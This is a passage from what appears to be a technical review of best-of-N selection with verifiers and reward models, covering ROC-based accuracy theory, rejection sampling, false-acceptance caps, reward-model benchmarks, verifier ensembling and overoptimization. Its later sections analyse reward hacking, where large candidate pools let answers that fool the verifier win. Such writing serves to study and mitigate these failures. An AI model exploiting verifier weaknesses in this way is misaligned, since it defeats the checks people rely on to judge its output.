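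For individual GSM8K questions, they generated 1,000 answers, estimated each verifier's ROC curve from them, and compared the predicted accuracy with simulated best-of-N selection. On question 2, with Llama-3.2-3B generating the answers, the predictions were within one percentage point of the simulated accuracy. But the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulated pools, and the theorem is exact for a given set of answers, so the test mainly confirms the algebra. It doesn't show how well a curve estimated from one set of answers predicts best-of-N accuracy on another.

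On question 58, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Their ROC curves were similar at the top right but had different slopes near the origin. Dorner and colleagues present this question as an especially clear illustration, so we can't infer from it how often such divergence happens.

They then ran the full GSM8K test set and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. On GSM8K the two verifiers were equally good in small pools, but a noticeable gap appeared in larger ones. A developer who compared them only on small pools would have seen no reason to choose the one with eight times as many parameters.

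### Rejection sampling compared with best-of-N

Best-of-N always generates N answers, even if the first is excellent. Rejection sampling generates one answer at a time and stops at the first that scores above a threshold. If the verifier accepts a share a of all answers, this takes 1/a answers on average, and the chance that the accepted answer is right is the verifier's precision:

$$a = t\,p + f(1-p), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{t\,p}{a}$$

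Dorner and colleagues proved that when the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of answers. With a perfect verifier and a pass rate of 0.1, rejection sampling needs ten answers on average and always ends with a right one, while best-of-ten succeeds 65% of the time. The difference arises because best-of-ten always generates ten answers, even when an early one is right or all ten are wrong.

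The advantage is smaller with an imperfect verifier. For the normally distributed scores in the earlier table and a pass rate of 0.5, best-of-four is right 74% of the time. Sampling until an answer passes a threshold that accepts a quarter of the answers also takes four generations on average, and is right 79% of the time.

On both full datasets, rejection sampling did better at small average numbers of samples, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. The theory predicts this convergence, because the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as the number of samples grows. Extra sampling can't take either method past that limit, which is the precision of the verifier's top scores. For practical reasons, Dorner and colleagues stopped rejection sampling after 25 samples and counted the task as failed if the verifier had accepted none.

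Best-of-N remains popular partly because the number of answers is fixed in advance and the model can generate them all at once. With rejection sampling, a developer must choose a threshold without knowing exactly how many answers the model will generate before one passes, and users can be left waiting on hard problems.

The two methods are easy to confuse because papers name them differently. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) calls the same procedure "accept-if-correct" and uses "rejection sampling" only for a method that sometimes accepts an answer the verifier has rejected.

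### When the verifier only accepts or rejects

Many verifiers give a verdict instead of a score, such as a set of software tests or a judge asked whether a proof is correct. Iyengar analyzes a selector that generates N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. The probability of success is

$$\text{success}_N = \frac{t\,p}{a}\left(1-(1-a)^N\right)$$

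The success rate is the verifier's precision times the chance that it accepts at least one answer. More candidates bring that chance close to 1 but don't change the precision, so false acceptances cap the success rate.

Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is therefore 18/26, or 69%. Sampling more candidates cannot raise the success rate above that. The table compares this verifier with two improved versions.

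| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18.0% | 48.5% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 20.0% | 52.2% | 71.1% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 18.0% | 51.5% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Oracle | | 20.0% | 59.0% | 97.2% | 100.0% |

With four candidates, eliminating false rejections helps slightly more than halving false acceptances. With 64 candidates, halving false acceptances adds almost 13 points, while eliminating false rejections adds only two. Rejecting a few right answers hardly matters in a large pool, because the pool contains others.

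The cap is much lower for hard problems. With the verifier from the first row of the table and a pass rate of 2%, precision is only 16%, because wrong answers outnumber right ones by 49 to 1. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures a verifier's benefit as its precision minus the generator's accuracy, which it calls "verifier gain". This gain is 49 points in the first row and 14 points at a pass rate of 2%.

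Dividing this limiting gain by the headroom, 1 − p, gives a simple expression for capture in very large pools:

$$\text{capture}_\infty = \frac{p}{a}\,(t-f)$$

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an equivalent result for sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The difference t − f is known as Youden's index, and for a verifier with only two verdicts it equals 2·AUC − 1. It is therefore also the capture at N = 2, if the selector picks at random when the verifier rejects both answers. With that fallback, we can write the capture for any pool size as

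$$\text{capture}_N = \frac{p}{a}\,(t-f)\,\frac{1-(1-a)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^{N-1}}$$

Capture falls as the pool grows if the share of answers the verifier accepts is larger than the share that are right (a > p), and rises if it is smaller. In the worked example, the verifier accepts 26% of answers and 20% are right, so capture falls from 0.80 at N = 2 to 0.75 at N = 4 and 0.62 in very large pools. A strict verifier shows the opposite pattern, as long as being strict makes it more precise.

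The best threshold for turning a verifier's score into a verdict depends on N. On SWE-Bench Verified, a language-model verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which chose settings using a small labeled sample, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

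### Real false acceptance rates

Published rates for language-model judges can be far worse than those in the worked example. Iyengar used verdicts from eight judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the right answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.5, these rates would cap success at 65%.

Asking more judges doesn't always help. A majority vote over nine verdicts accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. False acceptances grew by a larger factor than true acceptances, which lowers precision. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts beat one by 1.2 points at N = 4 and 4.8 points at N = 64.

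Iyengar first predicted the GPQA improvement from acceptance rates pooled over all questions, which gave 3.7 points at N = 4 and 10.0 at N = 64, at least twice the actual improvements. The judges' acceptance rates varied with question difficulty, which the pooled rates didn't reflect. Applying the formula to each question's rates and then averaging the results gave predictions within 0.2 points of the actual improvements.

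Choosing the answer with the highest score can avoid the cap imposed by a lenient verdict, because scores can differ among the accepted answers. On MATH-500, a score that combined many weak verifiers selected a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time from pools of 4 to 64 answers, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same score reached only about 43%, less than a single judge's verdict.

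The false acceptance rate also changes with the generator. Iyengar measured it for the standard tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, using a more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A better generator raises the pass rate, but its mistakes are also harder to catch, so the cap rises by less than it would if the false acceptance rate stayed the same.

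### Predicting large pools from small ones

High capture in small pools does not guarantee good results in large ones, and neither does steady improvement. Dorner and colleagues proved that for any verifier whose accuracy tends to a limit below 1 as the pool grows, and for any chosen N, other verifiers have almost exactly the same accuracy up to that N but eventually tend to an accuracy of 0 or 1.

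Their construction changes only the extreme left of the ROC curve. Suppose the pass rate is 0.5 and a verifier scores one in every 1,000 wrong answers above all right answers. A pool of four has about a 0.2% chance of containing such an answer, so the loss is at most 0.2 percentage points, too small for an ordinary test to detect. The chance rises to 39% in a pool of 1,000 and to over 99% in a pool of 10,000.

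If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall below its level in small pools as the pool grows, but it could stay at that level or rise to 100%.

This result concerns what is logically possible, but typical verifiers may be more predictable. Iyengar tried to forecast success in large pools by estimating pass rates and acceptance rates from a small labeled sample for each task. The alternative was to fit a power law, a standard curve for extrapolating to larger N. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

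| Task and verifier | Largest N | Error of the formula | Error of the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verdicts | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, real tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, real tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, verdicts from a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, highest score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems. The formula's biggest advantage came with simulated verdicts, partly because the simulation used a constant false acceptance rate, which creates the kind of cap the formula predicts. With real tests, the advantage was less than a point.

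The formula did worse than the power law for selection by highest score, the usual form of best-of-N, even though the largest pool had only 16 candidates. The forecast was very sensitive to the few highest scores. When Iyengar replaced the observed distribution of those scores with a normal one, one forecast went from five points too high to seven points too low.

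## Reward-model benchmarks: do better verifiers give larger gains?

Few developers have an ROC curve for every task, and many choose a reward model from a public leaderboard. Leaderboard scores are measured on other prompts and other models' answers, so they are useful for best-of-N only if higher-scoring reward models also pick better answers from the developer's own candidate pools.

To test this, researchers have many reward models choose from the same candidate pools, then measure the correlation across models between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen candidates. Because the pools are the same, every model has the same random baseline and headroom, so any difference in results is a difference in capture. A high correlation means that the benchmark ranks the reward models in roughly the right order, though capture could still be low for all of them.

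Older benchmarks mostly use pairwise accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one right answer and three wrong ones for most prompts, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Random scoring succeeds 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% is a capture of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.60. Capture in actual use may be very different, because the benchmark's answers come from 20 different models, some of which were told to make subtle errors or stray from the question.

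The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic (Focus) and questions with several equally good answers (Ties). About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so the benchmark is less likely to overlap with the tasks on which it is meant to predict performance.

### Results for 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, and used each of 113 reward models to select the best one. The prompts came from seven test sets covering maths, programming, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. Across the reward models, the average benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result.

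The benchmark's factuality domain was the best single predictor of results. The maths domain predicted results on maths and programming especially well, while the Focus and Ties domains were weaker predictors. The benchmark predicted results less well on two of the test sets, IFEval (instruction following) and PopQA (factual questions). Results on those two correlate less with results on the other test sets, so a general score may not suit them.

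The choice of generator also matters. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers were right for the results to help much in evaluating the reward models. The 0.87 therefore applies to a generator they chose partly because its answers varied in quality. A benchmark score would be less informative about a generator that already does well on the task.

### Which benchmark predicts best?

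A few very bad reward models can make a benchmark seem to predict best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues list the scores of 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. They deliberately made three of these models bad by training them on preference data with the labels flipped. The worst scores 6% on RewardBench 2, far below chance, and its picks average 20.8 points on the seven test sets. The 14 normal reward models each average between 48.0 and 56.4.

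Two of the benchmarks in the comparison come from Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They wanted to predict how good a language model becomes when trained with a given reward model. Running that training for every candidate is too expensive, so they used cheaper proxy tasks. One set uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other uses answers that are objectively right or wrong. In earlier results from a third benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-N improvements in programming and maths.

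We calculated the correlations below from the published scores. The last column gives the best-of-16 result of whichever normal reward model ranks first on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all 17 | Correlation, 14 normal models | Result of the top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 54.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 56.4 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 55.7 |
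| Frick and colleagues, right or wrong | 0.96 | 0.85 | 56.4 |
| Frick and colleagues, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 54.2 (average of two tied) |

All five benchmarks appear to predict best-of-16 performance very well when the deliberately bad models are included. Without those models, the correlation drops to 0.43 for the original RewardBench and 0.65 for RewardBench 2. Two reward models cause much of the drop. They score about 66% and 67% on RewardBench 2 but average only 49 to 50 points in best-of-16, about the same as a deliberately bad model that scores about 42% on RewardBench 2.

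Human votes have the highest correlation, even though most of the test sets have objectively right answers. The right-or-wrong benchmark has an unfair advantage because it includes MATH and IFEval, which are also among the seven test sets. I wouldn't trust the order much, because there are only 14 models and several differ only in their training settings. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.65 correlation would run from about 0.2 to 0.9.

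Picking a reward model from a leaderboard is a best-of-N selection with the benchmark as the verifier. A random choice among the 14 reward models would average 52.4 points. RewardBench 2 happens to rank the best one first, so its capture is 1, while the human votes have a capture of only 0.44 despite their higher correlation. In a single pool like this one, correlation and capture can easily rank two verifiers differently.

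### Best-of-N results and training results

The benchmarks are much less reliable for choosing a reward model to train with. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning. Nine of them had RewardBench 2 scores ranging from about 50% to 69%, yet the models they produced all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 points on nine tests. The reward model with the highest best-of-16 score raised the average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to its being built on a different base model from the one being trained.

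An earlier paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the performance of the resulting language model. For a fixed budget, it recommends collecting more answers per prompt rather than more prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* likewise favors comparing one right answer with many wrong ones. It reports that scores on its own benchmark correlate strongly with the results of optimization, while RewardBench scores correlate weakly.

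*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) responds to the same weak correlations by studying overoptimization. This happens when pushing the reward higher stops improving true quality or starts to lower it. The paper concludes that benchmark designers should use the degree of overoptimization as a tool rather than as the end goal. A benchmark that predicts when a reward model will fail under heavy optimization isn't necessarily the best guide to which reward model will choose well among a few answers.

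### When the verifier resembles the generator

Reward models tend to favor answers from the model they were built from. Malik and colleagues used groups of reward models to rank eight generators' answers to 977 prompts. Each group ranked answers from its own base model, or from closely related models, somewhat higher than the other groups did. This bias is harmless if all the candidates come from one generator, since it raises all their scores. But a verifier that shares a generator's tendencies may also miss that generator's mistakes.

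*When Does Verification Pay Off?* examines whether better verifiers give larger gains, using 37 language models and nine benchmarks of maths, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. The verifiers reason about an answer and then label it correct or incorrect. To test verifier gain (the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy), the researchers paired 12 generators with 12 verifiers and sampled up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. Verifier gain correlated considerably more strongly with the actual improvement when the limit was ten attempts than when it was three. This makes sense because verifier gain is the improvement expected with unlimited sampling.

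Verifier gain can still overstate the improvement, because it calculates precision over the pooled answers to all problems. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a benchmark has one problem with a pass rate of 0.9 and another with a pass rate of 0.1. Precision is 99% on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one, so unlimited sampling would be right 74% of the time on average. Pooled precision is 90%, because most of the accepted answers are for the easy problem. Since the average pass rate is 50%, verifier gain is 40 points, while the real limit is 24. If pooling inflated all the predictions by a similar factor, a correlation between predicted and actual gains wouldn't reveal the error.

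The study found the largest gains when the verifier and generator came from different families, smaller gains within a family, and the smallest when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. The researchers suggest that recent reasoning models have less to gain from a second check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

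Headroom, which can't exceed the generator's error rate, could explain part of this pattern. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is strong, but many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker. Generator strength could also explain the higher false acceptance rate, since a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to spot, as with the HumanEval programs in the last section. A fairer comparison would hold the generator fixed and compare related and unrelated verifiers of equal ability.

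Gains were also larger for school and competition maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it, but checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Predicting the gain from the candidates alone

If the verifier is fixed, differences in gain come from the generator and the tasks. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2026) try to predict these differences without running the reward model. They tested 56 configurations, 40 for maths and 16 for programming, from three model families and six training methods. For each configuration, they generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, at three temperatures, and measured how much accuracy improved over a single answer when one reward model selected the answer.

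Their predictor is a linear regression on four features:

- how much the share of the most common answer varies from prompt to prompt
- the median entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread over more alternatives
- how much the answers vary in length
- how early the first right answer appears.

Zhang and Li held out one model checkpoint and task domain at a time. The predicted gains had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (95% margin ±0.13) with the measured gains.

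The figure seems sound for this set of configurations, but mean answer entropy alone does almost as well as the full four-feature predictor. On a matched set of 50 configurations, the full predictor reached 0.890 and entropy alone reached 0.889. The share of answer pairs that agree, a closely related statistic, reached only 0.57.

Entropy probably works because it tracks headroom, which is small when the answers are nearly identical. None of the features uses the reward model's scores, so they can't measure how well it chooses. Consistent with this, the same predictor had a correlation of 0.85 with the gains from a second reward model that wasn't used to fit it. Zhang and Li's main comparison omits an obvious baseline, headroom itself, which anyone with 64 labeled answers per prompt can calculate directly.

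The predictor is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task. An earlier version with 18 features had a correlation of −0.56 when Zhang and Li held out all the programming configurations. For programs, their agreement measure compares only function names and argument lists, so it can treat a working program and a broken one as the same answer. The earlier version also could not predict the gains from majority voting, with a correlation of 0.00.

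The method can still save compute. Scoring the answers takes about 30 GPU-minutes per configuration, compared with 6 to 12 for generating them. Fitting the predictor requires about 19 fully scored configurations, so total compute falls once a developer can use it to skip scoring more than about 19 others.

### Averaging several verifiers

A developer who can't find a better verifier can combine several mediocre ones. Suppose k verifiers each have a within-task correlation of ρ with quality and a correlation of r with one another, and we standardize their scores before adding them up. The covariance of the sum with standardized quality is kρ. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)r, because there are k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

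$$\rho_{\text{mean}} = \frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)r}} = \frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

The average of the scores has the same correlation as their sum. As k grows, this correlation approaches ρ/√r. The table shows the result for verifiers with ρ = 0.3.

| Correlation between verifiers (r) | 2 verifiers | 5 verifiers | 33 verifiers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
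| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

In the first row, r equals ρ², the correlation we would expect if the verifiers agree only because they all respond to true quality. Their errors are then independent, so averaging the scores of enough verifiers removes the errors. If r is above ρ², the verifiers share some errors, and averaging doesn't remove those.

With r = 0.3, five verifiers raise the correlation from 0.30 to 0.45, which increases the gain by half in the Gaussian model. With four candidates, this gives about the same gain as using one verifier with ten candidates. Going from five verifiers to 33 raises the correlation by only another 0.08. The eight judges in Iyengar's data often accepted the same wrong answers, which suggests that r can be well above ρ² in practice.

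As with the video selectors, equal weights can hurt when verifiers differ in quality. Suppose one verifier has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, four others have correlations of 0.1, and every pair of verifiers has a correlation of 0.1. The plain average of all five then has a correlation of only 0.34 with true quality, which is worse than using the best verifier alone. With the best possible weights, the five together reach 0.51.

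### Weaver: estimating the weights without labels

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, faced this problem with 33 reward models and language-model judges, whose picks differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 points. Weights fitted to labeled answers beat equal weights by 7.8 points on average and by up to 11.2, but the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same answers. When they used labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

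Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It turns every score into an accept-or-reject vote and discards the least useful verifiers. If the remaining verifiers make independent mistakes, the covariance between the votes of verifiers i and j is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V_i, V_j) = p(1-p)\,(t_i - f_i)(t_j - f_j)$$

where p is the overall share of right answers, and t and f are each verifier's true and false acceptance rates. Suppose p is 0.5 and the covariances among three verifiers are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. If all three are better than chance, the only solution is that their values of t − f are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Weaver fits similar equations to all pairs of verifiers at once, and needs labels for only about five to ten questions to estimate p.

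The independence assumption, which matches the first row of the table above, is probably too optimistic. If two verifiers make the same mistakes, their votes covary more, and the method will overestimate the accuracy of both. Pooling the votes over all questions can also inflate the estimates, because two verifiers that can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones will often agree.

The reported gains are still large. Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% with answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report improvements of 14.5% over a single answer, 13.5% over majority voting and 17.1% over an unweighted average of the verifiers. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 7.8 points that weights fitted on the labels gained over a plain average, so the two comparisons probably use different baselines. They say Weaver's result matches OpenAI's older o3-mini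 model, for which the paper gives two different averages, 86.7% and 88.2%.

These results fit the idea that combining verifiers can raise capture, but they don't test the formula. Testing it would require each verifier's within-task correlations with correctness and with the other verifiers.

Running 33 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

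## Large candidate pools: when the highest scores go to bad answers

As the pool grows, best-of-N depends on a smaller fraction of scores at the top, while a correlation averages over all candidates. With 1,000 candidates, half of all winners come from the top 0.07% of the score distribution. For some video verifiers, capture already fell between four and 16 candidates. In much larger pools, overoptimization (also called reward hacking) can make the selected answers worse in absolute terms.

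### A verifier that is right 99% of the time

Suppose quality is standard normal and the verifier's score equals the true quality for 99% of candidates. The other 1% have some feature that fools the verifier, and they get a score of 5 whatever their quality. The covariance of score and quality is 0.99, and the variance of the scores is 0.99 + 0.01 × 25 − 0.05² = 1.2375, so

$$\rho = \frac{0.99}{\sqrt{1.2375}} \approx 0.89$$

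Spearman's rank correlation is even higher, at 0.98, because the fives can't distort ranks as much as they distort raw scores.

A genuine score exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million candidates, so a candidate with the misleading feature almost always wins if the pool contains one. Its expected quality is zero, the same as a random candidate's. With probability 0.99^N the pool contains none and the verifier picks the best candidate, so capture is 0.99^N. The table compares the actual gain with the Gaussian prediction, ρ·m_N, in standard deviations of quality.

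| Candidates (N) | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 23 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.23 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at about 23 candidates. The verifier's top pick from 100 candidates is worse on average than its top pick from four, and with 1,000 candidates the verifier is useless.

More generally, if a share ε of candidates has such a feature, capture is (1 − ε)^N, which drops to about 37% when N reaches 1/ε. Like the rare high-scoring wrong answers in the maths example, a feature found in one candidate per 1,000 is easy to miss in a small test, but it removes most of the gain in pools of several thousand, even though the correlation would still be 0.99.

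### The classic experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings for so many candidates would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one reward model, the "gold" model, as true quality. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on labels from the gold model and used them to select answers. As they optimized more against a proxy, the gold score of the selected answers first rose and then fell.

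They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers away from the generator's. For best-of-N, d depends only on N, and their fitted curve is

$$d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}, \qquad \text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the improvement fades.

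The curve is closely related to the Gaussian formula because the expected maximum m_N is between 1.28 and 1.33 times d for pools of 2 to 1,000 candidates. If β were zero, the gain would be almost proportional to m_N, as in the Gaussian model, and capture would be nearly constant. With a positive β and normally distributed gold scores, capture falls roughly linearly as d increases. When the gold score peaks, at d = α/(2β), capture is half what it is in very small pools, so a developer who tracked capture would see the problem long before average quality started to fall.

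The gain declines slowly after the peak because d grows slowly with N. If the gain peaks at 1,000 candidates, it is still at 97% of its maximum at 10,000. This decline is much gentler than the collapse in the example above, where a single misleading feature always gets the top score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that α and β change smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy, which let the researchers predict the gold score for proxies of different sizes. Larger generators gained less from selection, but they overoptimized by about the same amount and peaked at about the same d. The design's main weakness is that the gold standard is itself a reward model, and a proxy trained on that model's labels may make different mistakes from one trained on human choices.

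Later experiments found the same rise and fall when answers are objectively right or wrong, including the drop on GSM8K that Yu and colleagues measured. But newer results show that a decline isn't inevitable, even with thousands of candidates.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

Best-of-N sampling selects a right answer only if the highest-scoring right candidate scores higher than every wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this to explain why accuracy rises in some cases and falls in others as N grows.

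With a pass rate of p, a pool of N contains about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if the AUC is above 0.5. In very large pools, accuracy depends on which group has more of the extremely high scores. These two conditions are independent, so there are four possible patterns. If scores are normally distributed, the means determine whether accuracy rises or falls at first, and the standard deviations determine whether it eventually rises or falls.

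| Group with the higher mean score | Group with the larger spread | Accuracy as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

The third row is what Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean stays fixed while the second term keeps growing, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins, however far behind its mean is. Setting the two maxima equal gives the pool size at which the wrong answers catch up:

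$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. n* is only a rough guide to the best pool size, and small changes in the inputs can change it a lot. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 3,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but only 7 if it is 1.5.

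Even when accuracy approaches 100%, it does so much more slowly than with an oracle, whose failure rate (1 − p)^N shrinks exponentially. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers have the same spread, with means one standard deviation apart. Increasing the pool from 100 to 10,000 cuts the error rate by a factor of only about three.

### Accuracy with up to 8,192 candidates

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on stored answers to problems from MATH, GSM8K, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of formal olympiad-level maths problems. They used 2,878 problem-generator pairs, each with 10,000 answers. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated 1,000 pools of each size.

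Right answers had a higher mean score in every setting with reported averages, and wrong answers had a larger variance in 16 of 18 settings. Both patterns held for 71% of individual problems, so the Gaussian theory implies that accuracy should eventually fall for most problems as N grows.

The table shows the percent accuracy of four of the reward models. The last three columns cover only the problems that Yano and colleagues classify as showing reward hacking.

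| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacking, N = 32 | Hacking, N = 8,192 | Hacking, 8,192 with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

Average accuracy over all problems kept rising with every reward model, but sampling 256 times as many answers raised it by only three to six points.

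The steep falls in the hacking columns are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how those problems were chosen. If they were chosen because accuracy fell on them, the selection exaggerates the decline. The pools of 8,192 also came from only 10,000 stored answers, so the result for each problem depends on a handful of top-scoring answers and can easily be very high or very low by chance.

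Although 71% of problems meet the condition for an eventual fall, average accuracy keeps rising, partly because the turning point can lie beyond the largest pool. Putting the published averages into the formula gives an n* of a few tens of candidates for the RAMO reward model on GSM8K, but over 10,000 for Skywork's Llama-based model on MATH.

The scores also aren't normally distributed. For MATH answers from Pythia-12B scored by Skywork Qwen3-8B, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on only 9% of the sets of wrong answers, and a skewed version passed on 41%. On GSM8K, most of the score distributions have a long lower tail and a short upper one. A larger variance among wrong answers may then mean only that some get very low scores, which doesn't matter in best-of-N. The variance condition is therefore a warning sign rather than a reliable prediction. The general version of the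 theory avoids this problem by comparing the upper tails directly, but estimating those tails takes far more data.

### Stopping early without labels

A developer would like to stop sampling before accuracy falls. The formula for n* requires the score distributions of right and wrong answers, but in ordinary use nobody knows which answers are right. Yano and colleagues estimate these distributions by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores seen so far. They treat the group with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower group has the larger spread and the number of candidates has reached the estimated n*, they stop and return the best answer so far. They always generate at least 32 candidates, because the formula is unreliable for small pools.

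In practice, the rule's main benefit is that it needs fewer samples. With a limit of 8,192 candidates, it saved 21% to 32% of them. Accuracy over all problems changed by less than 0.1 points for the three Skywork models and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth model in the table. On the hacking problems, the rule reduced the decline in accuracy but didn't prevent it. With Skywork Qwen3-1.7B, for example, accuracy still halved, from 15.8% to 7.9%.

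The rule can misclassify wrong answers as right, since wrong answers had the higher mean score on 11% of problems. This is harmful only if the scores of right answers also vary more, because accuracy would then recover in larger pools and the rule might stop too soon. Both conditions held on 1.4% of problems.

Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five variants of an earlier stopping method. A method that stopped early on one problem could generate more answers on others. At an average of 32 answers per problem, all the methods scored within 0.2 points of one another. At an average of 1,024, the new rule reached 33.9%, compared with 31.5% to 32.2% for the four variants that could use that many.

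### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Stopping early limits the number of bad answers in the pool, but a better score could avoid picking them at all. Yu and colleagues argue that a reward model is reasonably accurate on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones. A large pool contains more unusual answers, and some of them will get undeservedly high scores. Their method, which they call caution, lowers the score of an answer according to how unfamiliar it is:

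$$\text{adjusted score} = S - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$$

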